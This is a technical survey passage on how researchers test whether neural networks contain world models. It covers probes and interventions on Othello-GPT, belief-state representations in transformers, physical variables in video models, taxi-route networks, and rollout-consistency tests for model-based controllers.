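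The researchers ran an existing robot controller inside each model, with 20 starting scenes and 8 attempts at each, and had two vision-language models judge whether it succeeded. They also tested how well a separate network could work out the robot's actions from the predicted codes, and how accurately a planner could recover the four actions that lead from one real code to another. These are the results for the smaller version of the diffusion network:

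| Encoder | Training target | Controller succeeds | Actions readable (correlation) | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | rebuild image | 17% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| VA-VAE | rebuild image | 18% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Cosmos | rebuild image | 24% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | predict codes | 34% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Web-DINO | match views of an image | 21% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 | match image and text | 33% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

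The semantic encoders do better on both tests that involve actions. The success rates are less clear, since Web-DINO scores slightly below Cosmos and the standard error is about three percentage points. A high success rate also doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model in which every grasp worked would score 100% even if the real robot often dropped things. The action tests are better evidence because they compare the codes with movements the robot actually made.

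With a larger diffusion network, the VAE gave the best pictures on several measures, and the gap in success rates narrowed. But Nilaksh and colleagues found that the VAE and Cosmos still had larger errors in single-step planning than every semantic encoder. Better pictures didn't make the effects of actions as easy to recover as they were with the semantic encoders. One possible reason is that the gripper covers few pixels, so an encoder trained to reproduce images gains little by storing it. The encoders also differ in size, training data and code length, so the training target may not explain the whole difference.

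Shortening the semantic codes from about 1,000 numbers per image patch to 96 generally improved the pictures and the controller's success, but it made planning less accurate. For V-JEPA 2.1, the error over four steps rose from 0.42 to 0.55, about the same as VA-VAE's. The shorter codes apparently lost some of the detail needed to tell similar movements apart.

The two groups of encoders also tended to lead to different mistakes. Models that used the VAE or Cosmos could produce a sharp picture with the wrong object in it, such as a stray basket or towel. Models with semantic codes usually showed the right action but got its extent wrong. In one example, the simulated robot didn't open a drawer far enough. Such a prediction may be good enough for judging whether a robot has understood an instruction, but not for a controller that has to reach into the drawer.

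## Reading states from inside trained networks

Vakalis's probes showed what information a network's code contained. Researchers have also probed networks that predict board-game moves, symbols from a random process, or motion in videos, to see whether the networks' internal variables match those of the system that produced the data. Many of these researchers also change a network's internal activity and watch the output, because a probe alone can't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

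### Probes and interventions

To make a probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs whose true state is known and records its activations, the numbers its units produce at some layer. The researcher then fits a simple function that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations, and tests it on inputs not used in the fitting. In a linear probe, this function is a weighted sum of the activations.

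The probe has to be simple because a large enough one could calculate the board from a bare list of moves. Its success would then not show that the network itself represents the board.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then let the network finish its calculation. If the output changes to match the new reading, the network was using that information or something closely tied to it. Setting one variable to zero in a cart emulator was a simple intervention.

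### Criteria for a world model inside a network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build their definition of a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* on probing. In their example of the robot vacuum cleaner, w is the state of the living room, the camera turns it into an image α(w), and the first part of the network turns the image into activations f₁(α(w)). The network contains a world model if a simple function g of the activations gives the robot's place on the floor plan:

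g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is the simplification that takes the real room to the floor plan. Both g and φ must be simple. Otherwise one could pick any g at all and call its result a model of the room.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. One is that a world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. By Takens's theorem, a network that receives enough successive readings from one sensor may already have the system's whole state in its input, in different coordinates, so finding the state inside the network is not evidence that training put it there.

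A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. When Vakalis added an output for predicting the hidden constant θ, θ became readable inside the network, but it was not emergent in this sense because the task required the network to predict it.

Finally, a world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. The network generated favourable text when the researchers fixed that unit at 1 and unfavourable text when they fixed it at 0.

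The definition does not yet cover the effects of actions, so a network can have a world model in this sense without being an emulator. It excludes lookup tables because disputes about world models concern how a system works, and often whether it will also succeed on new cases.

Requiring a linear probe doesn't exclude every lookup table. Suppose the table for the elbow has 2,430 units, one for each stored sequence, and the unit for the matching sequence switches on. A linear probe can read the angle perfectly by giving each unit a weight equal to the angle at which its sequence ends. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control that would detect such a table: replace the first part of the network with a random function and see whether a probe does as well. A probe would do as well with the table, because shuffling the units makes no difference to how well it works. Testing the probe on sequences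 left out of the fitting would also detect the table, because the fitting wouldn't have set the weights for their units.

### Othello-GPT

The best-studied case is a network that learned the game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its present colour can depend on many of the earlier moves.

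Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, similar in design to a small language model, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict the next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training set, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation of whole games doesn't explain the network's accuracy.

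They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, hardly better than their 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network they were still wrong at least 25% of the time, so the probes can't have been computing the board on their own. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

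To test whether the network uses this representation, they picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They repeated this at each of the last five layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from unaltered activations. If the altered board had nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's top nine predictions and counted illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

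The intervention worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. This is the strongest part of the evidence because no training game contained these boards. The network can't have learned which moves follow from them, but it still predicted the moves that the rules allow.

### Choosing the wrong variables

The nonlinear form of the representation turned out to depend on how the experimenters had labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes were then almost perfect. These are their accuracies at three of the eight points in the network where they measured:

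| Probe | Labels | 1st point | 4th point | 7th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The linear probe for colour fails because a disc's colour depends on the product of two numbers. The first is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, so black discs have the pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and white discs have (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The two black pairs average to (0, 0), and so do the two white pairs, so any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same average for black discs as for white ones and can't separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

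The linear probes' 75% accuracy also fits this explanation. A probe that always identified empty squares, which are about 53% of the total, and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

The black/white and mine/yours labels contain the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The conversion is not linear, which is why a linear probe succeeds with one set of labels and fails with the other. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to predict moves for black and white alternately. Because the rules are the same for both players, the network needs to learn them only once if it represents pieces as "mine" and "yours".

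Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model of gravity with a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. Similarly, a linear probe for an arm's joint angles might fail on a network that stored the hand's position, even if that position determined the angles exactly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a variable, unless the experimenters have also probed for other forms of it.

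The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own by adding a fixed vector to the activations at every layer, in the direction their probe associated with "mine" for that square. The average error was 0.10 per board, about the same as with the earlier method. They could also remove a disc by adding the vector for "empty", with an error of 0.02.

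By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the network learned who owns each disc but not which squares are occupied. Occupancy is already a linear function of the input, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four central squares, which start full. Ownership also depends on the order of the moves and on which discs they trapped.

### Many local rules

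Othello-GPT can't track the board as a person would, by updating it after each move. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't apply 60 updates in a row. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move. A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) explains that this board is complete only in the later layers, and by the time those layers can read it, the network has already computed the current board.

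*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that the network instead combines many rules about small parts of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is usually right, since the opponent has probably just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is wrong if one of those discs still belongs to the player about to move, as can happen when the opponent's move trapped discs along a different line. Later layers then correct the error in the early layers.

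The report also describes 610 units that each respond almost exactly when the board contains one of a set of patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off such units in layers 3 to 6 made the move 1.5% less likely on average. Switching them off in the last layer made the move 15% more likely, so units there seem to suppress moves, possibly because the network learned from random play and has to spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only the collection of rules, but they can't rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

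The network doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Interventions on the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

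Othello-GPT only partly meets Grush's criterion, which includes the laws by which the variables change. It has variables that correspond to the squares of the board, and it responds correctly when researchers change them. But at each turn it mostly rebuilds the board from the list of moves instead of updating the previous board, and its rules for doing so are usually but not always correct. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for such cases by suggesting that an approximate match is evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour.

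### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. But in other tasks the input often leaves the state uncertain, as a blank frame did when the arm tip was under the cover. The best an observer can do then is keep a probability for each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after what it prints next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

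Suppose the observer reads a 1. The machine can't have been in Zero. It may have been in One, which always prints 1, or in Random, which does so half the time. One is therefore twice as likely as Random. The machine has since moved on, from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so the observer now believes that it is in Random with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. In general, if η is the row of probabilities and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of printing x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

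η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

After the digits 1, 0, the machine has either just moved from Random to Zero or from Zero to One. These are equally likely, so the observer gives Zero and One a probability of 1/2 each. After 0, 1, the machine must be in Random. Under both beliefs, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that differs. From Random it is certainly 0, while under the other belief it is 1 with probability 3/4. An observer who remembered only the prediction for the next digit could not tell the two beliefs apart and would predict less well one step later. The machine has three states, but an observer may hold seven different beliefs while reading its digits.

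Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on symbols from processes of this kind. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. A linear probe from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal in detail, including for inputs left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point landed in the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply a product of the fitting.

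In a second process, many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. The distances between its internal codes matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. No single layer, including the last, held the complete belief, so the probe worked only with the activations of all layers together.

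These networks therefore hold an observer's uncertainty about the process's state, rather than the state itself. The probe results leave open which process the beliefs are about, since infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same symbols. Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs to concern the smallest of these processes, which resembles Kalman's focus on realizations with the fewest variables. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, as in the formula above. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes how the network's attention mechanism could carry out a restricted form of this update.

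### Beliefs in large language models

Similar codes appear in language models not trained on such processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then read the beliefs, with the best R² ranging from 0.83 to 0.99.

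Those scores overstate the result, because probes also did surprisingly well for most of the processes when the letters were unrelated or each depended only on the one before. Such sequences contain little for a model to represent beliefs about. The better evidence is that sequences from the real process usually gave higher scores than these, by about as much as the theory predicts.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the models' activity at the last ten letters with activity corresponding to a different belief. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions close to what the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief includes a prediction for the next letter, so the intervention may have worked only through that prediction. Testing whether the rest of the belief matters requires changing the belief without changing the next prediction, for example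 from "certainly Random" to "Zero or One" in the printing machine, and checking the predictions after that. The researchers made such changes and traced them through later layers, but couldn't establish that the changes affect later predictions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact. It specifies the process, calculates the correct beliefs exactly, and then looks for them in the network. The right variables are therefore known in advance, unlike in a brain or a large video model.

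### Physical quantities in video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical variables in V-JEPA 2, which predicts codes for hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which fills in the missing pixels. They studied only the trained encoders, which take in video but no actions.

One test used pairs of videos, only one of which shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, probes on the early layers distinguished the two with around 50% accuracy. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

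In another test, a simulated ball rolled in a straight line at a known speed and direction. Probes could read its speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only after the same jump. As in Othello, what probes find depends on the choice of variables. A ball moving at 3 pixels per frame has a horizontal velocity of 3 if it rolls right and −3 if it rolls left. A layer that registers how much the picture changes, but not in which direction, contains the ball's speed but not its velocity. Probing only for horizontal and vertical velocity would have missed the speed information in the early layers.

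Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks don't work like a physics engine, which stores a few variables for each object and reuses them for every calculation. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the networks don't seem to derive one from the other. Direction was spread over dozens of dimensions, and the researchers had to change many of them together to control it. A linear mixture of two variables can't explain this, because it would occupy only two dimensions. Many units that each respond to a particular range of directions could explain it, and they would still record a single angle, so the finding concerns only the form in which the network stores direction.

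Another argument seems weaker. The part of the activity that encodes direction of motion hardly overlaps with the part that separates possible from impossible videos, which suggests that the networks don't reuse direction for this judgement. But a viewer can notice that a cube has become a cone without knowing which way it is moving, so we should expect little overlap for at least some of these videos.

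Probes for motion can also succeed without detecting motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compared several encoders with linear probes and found that motion direction was readable with 98.8% accuracy from V-JEPA, but also with 97.4% accuracy from SigLIP, which learned from still images and their captions. The object's position at the first time step was enough to give the answer, as could happen if objects that start on the left always move right. Two other tests separated the encoders better. V-JEPA scored 81% on whether a clip was running forwards or backwards and 81% on speed, while SigLIP scored 65% and 74%. The rolling-ball experiment probably doesn't have this flaw, because position should be readable in the early layers, yet probes there couldn't find the direction.

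*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) measured how far V-JEPA 2's activations move when only the colours of a video change. The shift was about 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer and 8% in the last. Physical changes mostly moved the activations in different directions from appearance changes, but about 6% of the shift from physical changes lay in the appearance directions, compared with 0.3% for randomly chosen directions. So a network that has learned to reduce the influence of colour may still partly confuse a change in appearance with a physical event.

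### Unused variables and wrong updates

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations fall into two groups, where one group contains the world model and all later calculations use only the other. In a network with enough activations, some linear function of them will probably pick out a simple fact about the world that the network doesn't use. Interventions can detect whether the network uses a variable if they change only that variable. The experiments with beliefs show that this is hard to guarantee when one variable partly determines another.

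A probe also doesn't show that the network updates the variable correctly. Suppose a model of the ring of eight cells finds the tip's cell from each camera image without error, but predicts a move of two cells instead of one on the command "clockwise". A probe applied after each image would still read the right cell every time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a simulated cart and pole. They gave a controller a model that contained the exact state, and added noise to the rule for predicting the next state. The current state remained perfectly readable, with an R² of 1, but the controller did worse as the noise increased.

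An intervention like those on Othello-GPT checks one step, from an altered state to the next output. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires that a proposed set of internal states also predict the transitions between states in held-out data, and that changing one state into another have the effect specific to that state. For a model that also takes actions, the corresponding test is a rollout, which compares the model's predicted states with the real ones over many steps.

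## Testing whether internal states change as the world does

Besides running rollouts, researchers can check a network's transitions by testing which histories it treats as the same state.

### Merging and separating histories

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Myhill and Nerode's theorem about indistinguishable histories to construct two tests for networks that predict sequences. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network allows continuations that are valid only after the first, and rejects them after the second.

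Earlier studies, including the first on Othello-GPT, checked whether the network's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show how little this test can reveal. In their version of Connect 4, the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and play continues until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because full columns are rare.

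They ran their tests on networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. In the compression test, the network generated 30 continuations after one route to an intersection. It failed if it assigned any turn in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after another route to the same intersection with the same destination.

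| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal routes with 10% detours | Legal routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. Some continuations are truly legal after one route but not after the other, and recall is the share of these that the network also treated as legal after one route but not the other.

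The last two columns come from a test in which the experimenters replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones (detours). Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced legal routes 99% of the time, and nearly all were the shortest possible. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 69% of its routes were legal. Its training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so about a third of the test routes would have included at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). Nearly every detour seems to have led to an illegal turn.

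Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

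The training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Random play and random walks reach the same state by many different paths, but experts take only a few of them.

### Where the taxi network went wrong

A driver with a good map can still take a wrong turn if he is mistaken about where he is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found this kind of error when they examined the inside of the random-walk network.

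Researchers found a direction in the network's activations for each intersection. To test whether the network used these directions, they replaced the direction for the current intersection with the one for an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose, in more than half of the trials, the move that reaches the destination from the substituted intersection.

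Next, they tested the transitions by inserting the code for an intersection, giving the network a move, and checking which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of the streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%. In a separate test, linear probes predicted the next intersection from the network's activity and the move, and were right 89% of the time at intersections not used to fit them. These figures are high for a choice among more than 4,000 intersections, but they don't show that every street is correct.

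The network was poor at keeping track of its position. It stores the codes for thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so the codes overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak and another intersection's code can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of fully legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

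Their results also show that the compression test partly measured how hard the rest of the ride was, not only whether the network had merged the two histories. They examined 146 pairs of routes from the test, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, the network's activity showed the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always represented the intersection correctly.

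This defence covers only networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections, and their probes predicted the next intersection correctly only 24% of the time. Vafa's probe had found the position in 91% of examples from that network, but such an average can hide failures at many rarely visited intersections. The conclusion that this network lacks a good map still seems right.

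Training networks to predict transitions may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on the random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, they found a smaller gain in compression, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the share of next intersections that their probes could predict rose from 82% to 95%.

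### Two conditions for a faithful model

Taxi routes have a finite number of states and a known map. For continuous motion, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare the model's internal codes with the world directly. Let f be the true rule that takes a state s and an action a to the next state. Let r(s) be the code that the model's encoder produces for state s, and let f̂ be the model's rule for predicting the next code. The model is faithful if

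f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a, and

r(s₁) ≠ r(s₂) whenever s₁ ≠ s₂.

The model of the ring that reads each cell correctly but moves the tip two cells in response to "clockwise" fails the first condition. From cell 2, it predicts the code for cell 4, but encoding the cell the tip actually reaches gives the code for cell 3. A collapsed model, which gives every cell the same code, passes the first condition but fails the second.

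To measure how far a model departs from the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, then give the model only the recorded actions and let it predict H steps ahead. They compare the predicted code ẑ with the code z that the encoder produces from the real observations up to that point:

LRC(H) = R²(z at step H, ẑ at step H).

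A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means no better than always guessing the average code. The score is the average of the R² values for each number in the code, calculated across 1,000 episodes, with more weight on numbers that vary more.

This weighting makes the score depend on the model's coordinates, although the two conditions don't depend on them. Suppose a code has two numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, and the model predicts them with R² values of 0.9 and 0.1. The LRC is (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/10 = 82%. Storing the second number at ten times the scale raises its variance to 100 and lowers the LRC to 17%, although the predictions are equivalent. Different types of model use very different codes, so differences in LRC between them are hard to interpret unless they are large.

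### High rewards with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the controller has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In CartPole, it has to do this by moving a cart. In Reacher, it has to touch a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers trained each system on each task with either the exact state or images as input, using four random seeds for each combination. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a controller along with the model. LeWM learns without rewards, so the researchers added a planner that searches for good actions by running the model forward.

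TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards with very inaccurate rollouts. The clearest case is a version of TD-MPC2 for CartPole that received one image at a time together with the true velocities. Its LRC was 80% after 10 steps and 5% after 30, yet its reward was 865, close to the 878 of the version trained on exact states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the models learn shortcuts for the task, or that the controller contains information that makes up for the model's errors. The controllers also receive a new observation at every step, so they don't have to rely on a prediction made 30 steps earlier.

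LeWM's planner relies more heavily on the rollouts. On CartPole, its reward was 757 with exact states but only 151 with images. When it received one image and the true velocities, its LRC after 30 steps was 94%, but its reward was only 195. The researchers explain that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so good predictions over 30 steps aren't enough to plan the whole movement.

Probes helped to show what the models' internal states were missing. In most conditions, the probes' errors were between 0% and 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers for positions and angles, and between 3% and 22% for velocities. Velocity errors were larger for models trained on images than for those trained on states. The image-trained models' predictions for CartPole visibly departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds at 0.02 seconds per step.

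Velocity is harder to learn from images because a single image doesn't contain it. When the researchers gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM one frame instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the shuffled control. Supplying the true velocities at the start of the rollout reduced the error to 1–2% and raised TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps from 30% to 81%. Supplying them didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because of where the velocity entered the network.

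LeWM could also fail when its input included velocity. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the image with the complete state of the cart and pole, scrambled by up to three layers of an invertible function. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. The scrambled input still contained all the information, so a change of coordinates can greatly affect whether a network learns a faithful model, even though the definition of a faithful model doesn't depend on the coordinates.

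The researchers also chose random actions for the test episodes, with occasional bursts of strong ones, to cover a wide range of states. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from the behaviour of their own controllers, while half of LeWM's training episodes used the same kind of random actions as the test. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect states that a good controller rarely visits. The test is fair because the definition covers every state and action, but it may understate how well the models perform near the states where their controllers use them.

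### Perfect probes and faulty dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated, without a trained network, that probes can read the state perfectly while noisy transitions make a controller worse. The planner's model was the true CartPole simulator with noise added. The LRC fell along with the rewards. The probes were bound to score perfectly, because the code is the state and a probe never uses the rule that produces the next code.

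They then stored the state in scrambled form. A linear probe now did poorly even when the transitions were exact, so its low score wrongly suggested a fault. A nonlinear probe still scored 1 however noisy the transitions became, so it failed to detect a real fault.

In the third version, the transitions were exact but the encoder was slightly noisy. The probes still scored well and the rewards could stay high, but the LRC fell sharply. This can happen because a falling pole magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 degrees that grows by 20% at each step reaches about 24 degrees after 30 steps. A low LRC can come from a slightly inaccurate starting code even if the dynamics are perfect, just as the taxi network could take wrong turns with a good map.

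### Does a model have to keep the whole state?

The second condition is very strict. Bisimulation lets a model of the ring leave out the blinking lamp, but such a model isn't faithful because it gives "cell 3, lamp on" and "cell 3, lamp off" the same code. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the whole state so that the same model can serve any task. That is a good reason to want a faithful model, but a model that keeps less of the state can still do its own task well.

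The first condition also limits what a model can leave out. If two states share a code, the model makes the same prediction for both, so the states that result from taking the same action in each must also share a code. Leaving out the lamp meets this requirement. Merging cells 1 and 7 because both are one step from cell 0 would violate it unless cells 2 and 0 also shared a code, because "clockwise" leads from cell 1 to cell 2 and from cell 7 to cell 0.

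For a controller with a single task, it seems more reasonable to list the variables that the task requires and check whether the model keeps them and updates them correctly. The models trained on images would still fail this weaker test, because the pole's angle was one of the quantities that drifted in their rollouts, and balancing the pole depends on it. Their main problem was predicting relevant variables badly rather than leaving out irrelevant ones.

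Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They studied three systems in simple settings without randomness and don't claim that all world models of this type have the same faults.

### Undoing and combining actions

Video models of real places are harder to test because nobody knows the true state in full. But the actions themselves provide some checks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, require that doing nothing changes nothing, that an action followed by its reverse leads back to the start, and that two actions in a row have the same effect as the combined action. If e is the action of doing nothing, a⁻¹ is the reverse of a, and a₁∘a₂ means a₁ followed by a₂, the conditions are

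f̂(s, e) = s,

f̂(f̂(s, a), a⁻¹) = s,

f̂(f̂(s, a₁), a₂) = f̂(s, a₁∘a₂).

Two models, Navigation World Models (NWM) and DIAMOND, were tested on recordings from a robot driving outdoors. A separate program estimated the camera's position and heading from the generated video, and the error combined the differences in both. NWM's average errors were 2.10 for doing nothing, 2.29 for reversing and 0.79 for combining, while DIAMOND's were 2.47, 2.38 and 1.12. Adding the three conditions to the training target reduced NWM's errors to 1.95, 1.95 and 0.60. These gains are modest, since the errors for the first two tests had standard deviations of about 1.

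The models also gave different results when Wang and colleagues repeated a test. Given the same image and actions, NWM produced paths that differed by an average of 0.65 over 16 frames and 1.52 over 64.

A model can pass all three tests and still be wrong, because they check only whether the effects it predicts for actions are consistent with each other. On the ring, a model that moves the tip two cells for every one commanded passes, because moving two cells forward and then two back returns it to the start. A model whose picture never changes also passes.

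A correct model can also fail if the experimenter chooses the wrong reverse action. Wang and colleagues reverse a command by changing the signs of its numbers, which is only approximately right when the robot turns. Suppose the robot drives forward 1 metre and then turns left by 5 degrees. The negated command makes it back up 1 metre along its new heading and then turn right, so it ends 9 centimetres from the start. With a turn of 90 degrees, the gap would be 1.4 metres. Negating the command doesn't undo the movement of the cart on the track either. A push of 1 followed by a push of −1 stops the cart but leaves it one unit further along.

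*WorldCycle* (2026) also uses reversal, but to train video models, because a round trip should end at the starting image, which is already known. In *Do-Undo Bench* (2025), Mahajan, Kadambi and colleagues tested whether image generators could show the result of an everyday action and then undo it. The models of the time did poorly.

*AnyGoal* (2026) describes a test that would detect the model with the unchanging picture. If an expert always chooses the same action in a given state, as with the braked cart, a model trained on that expert can have zero training error while ignoring actions. The test therefore checks the model's predictions for familiar states and actions in combinations the expert never chose. If the actions have different effects, a model that ignores them will get some of these predictions wrong.

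### Did the model receive the right action?

All of these rollout tests depend on the model receiving actions in the form it learned. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, found that NWM's public code prepared the robot's movements differently for rollouts than for training. The rollout code measured directions from the robot's heading at the start of the rollout instead of its current heading, left out a constant after the first prediction, and handled large turns differently. The two versions agree on the first prediction, so a single-step test would miss the problem.

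Correcting the actions, without retraining the model, reduced the average visual error over 16 seconds by 42%. Apon and colleagues also generated five futures for each of 50 clips, one with the clip's own actions and four with actions from other recordings. The future from the clip's own actions was closest to the real final image in 15 clips with the released code and in 40 with corrected actions, compared with 10 expected by chance.

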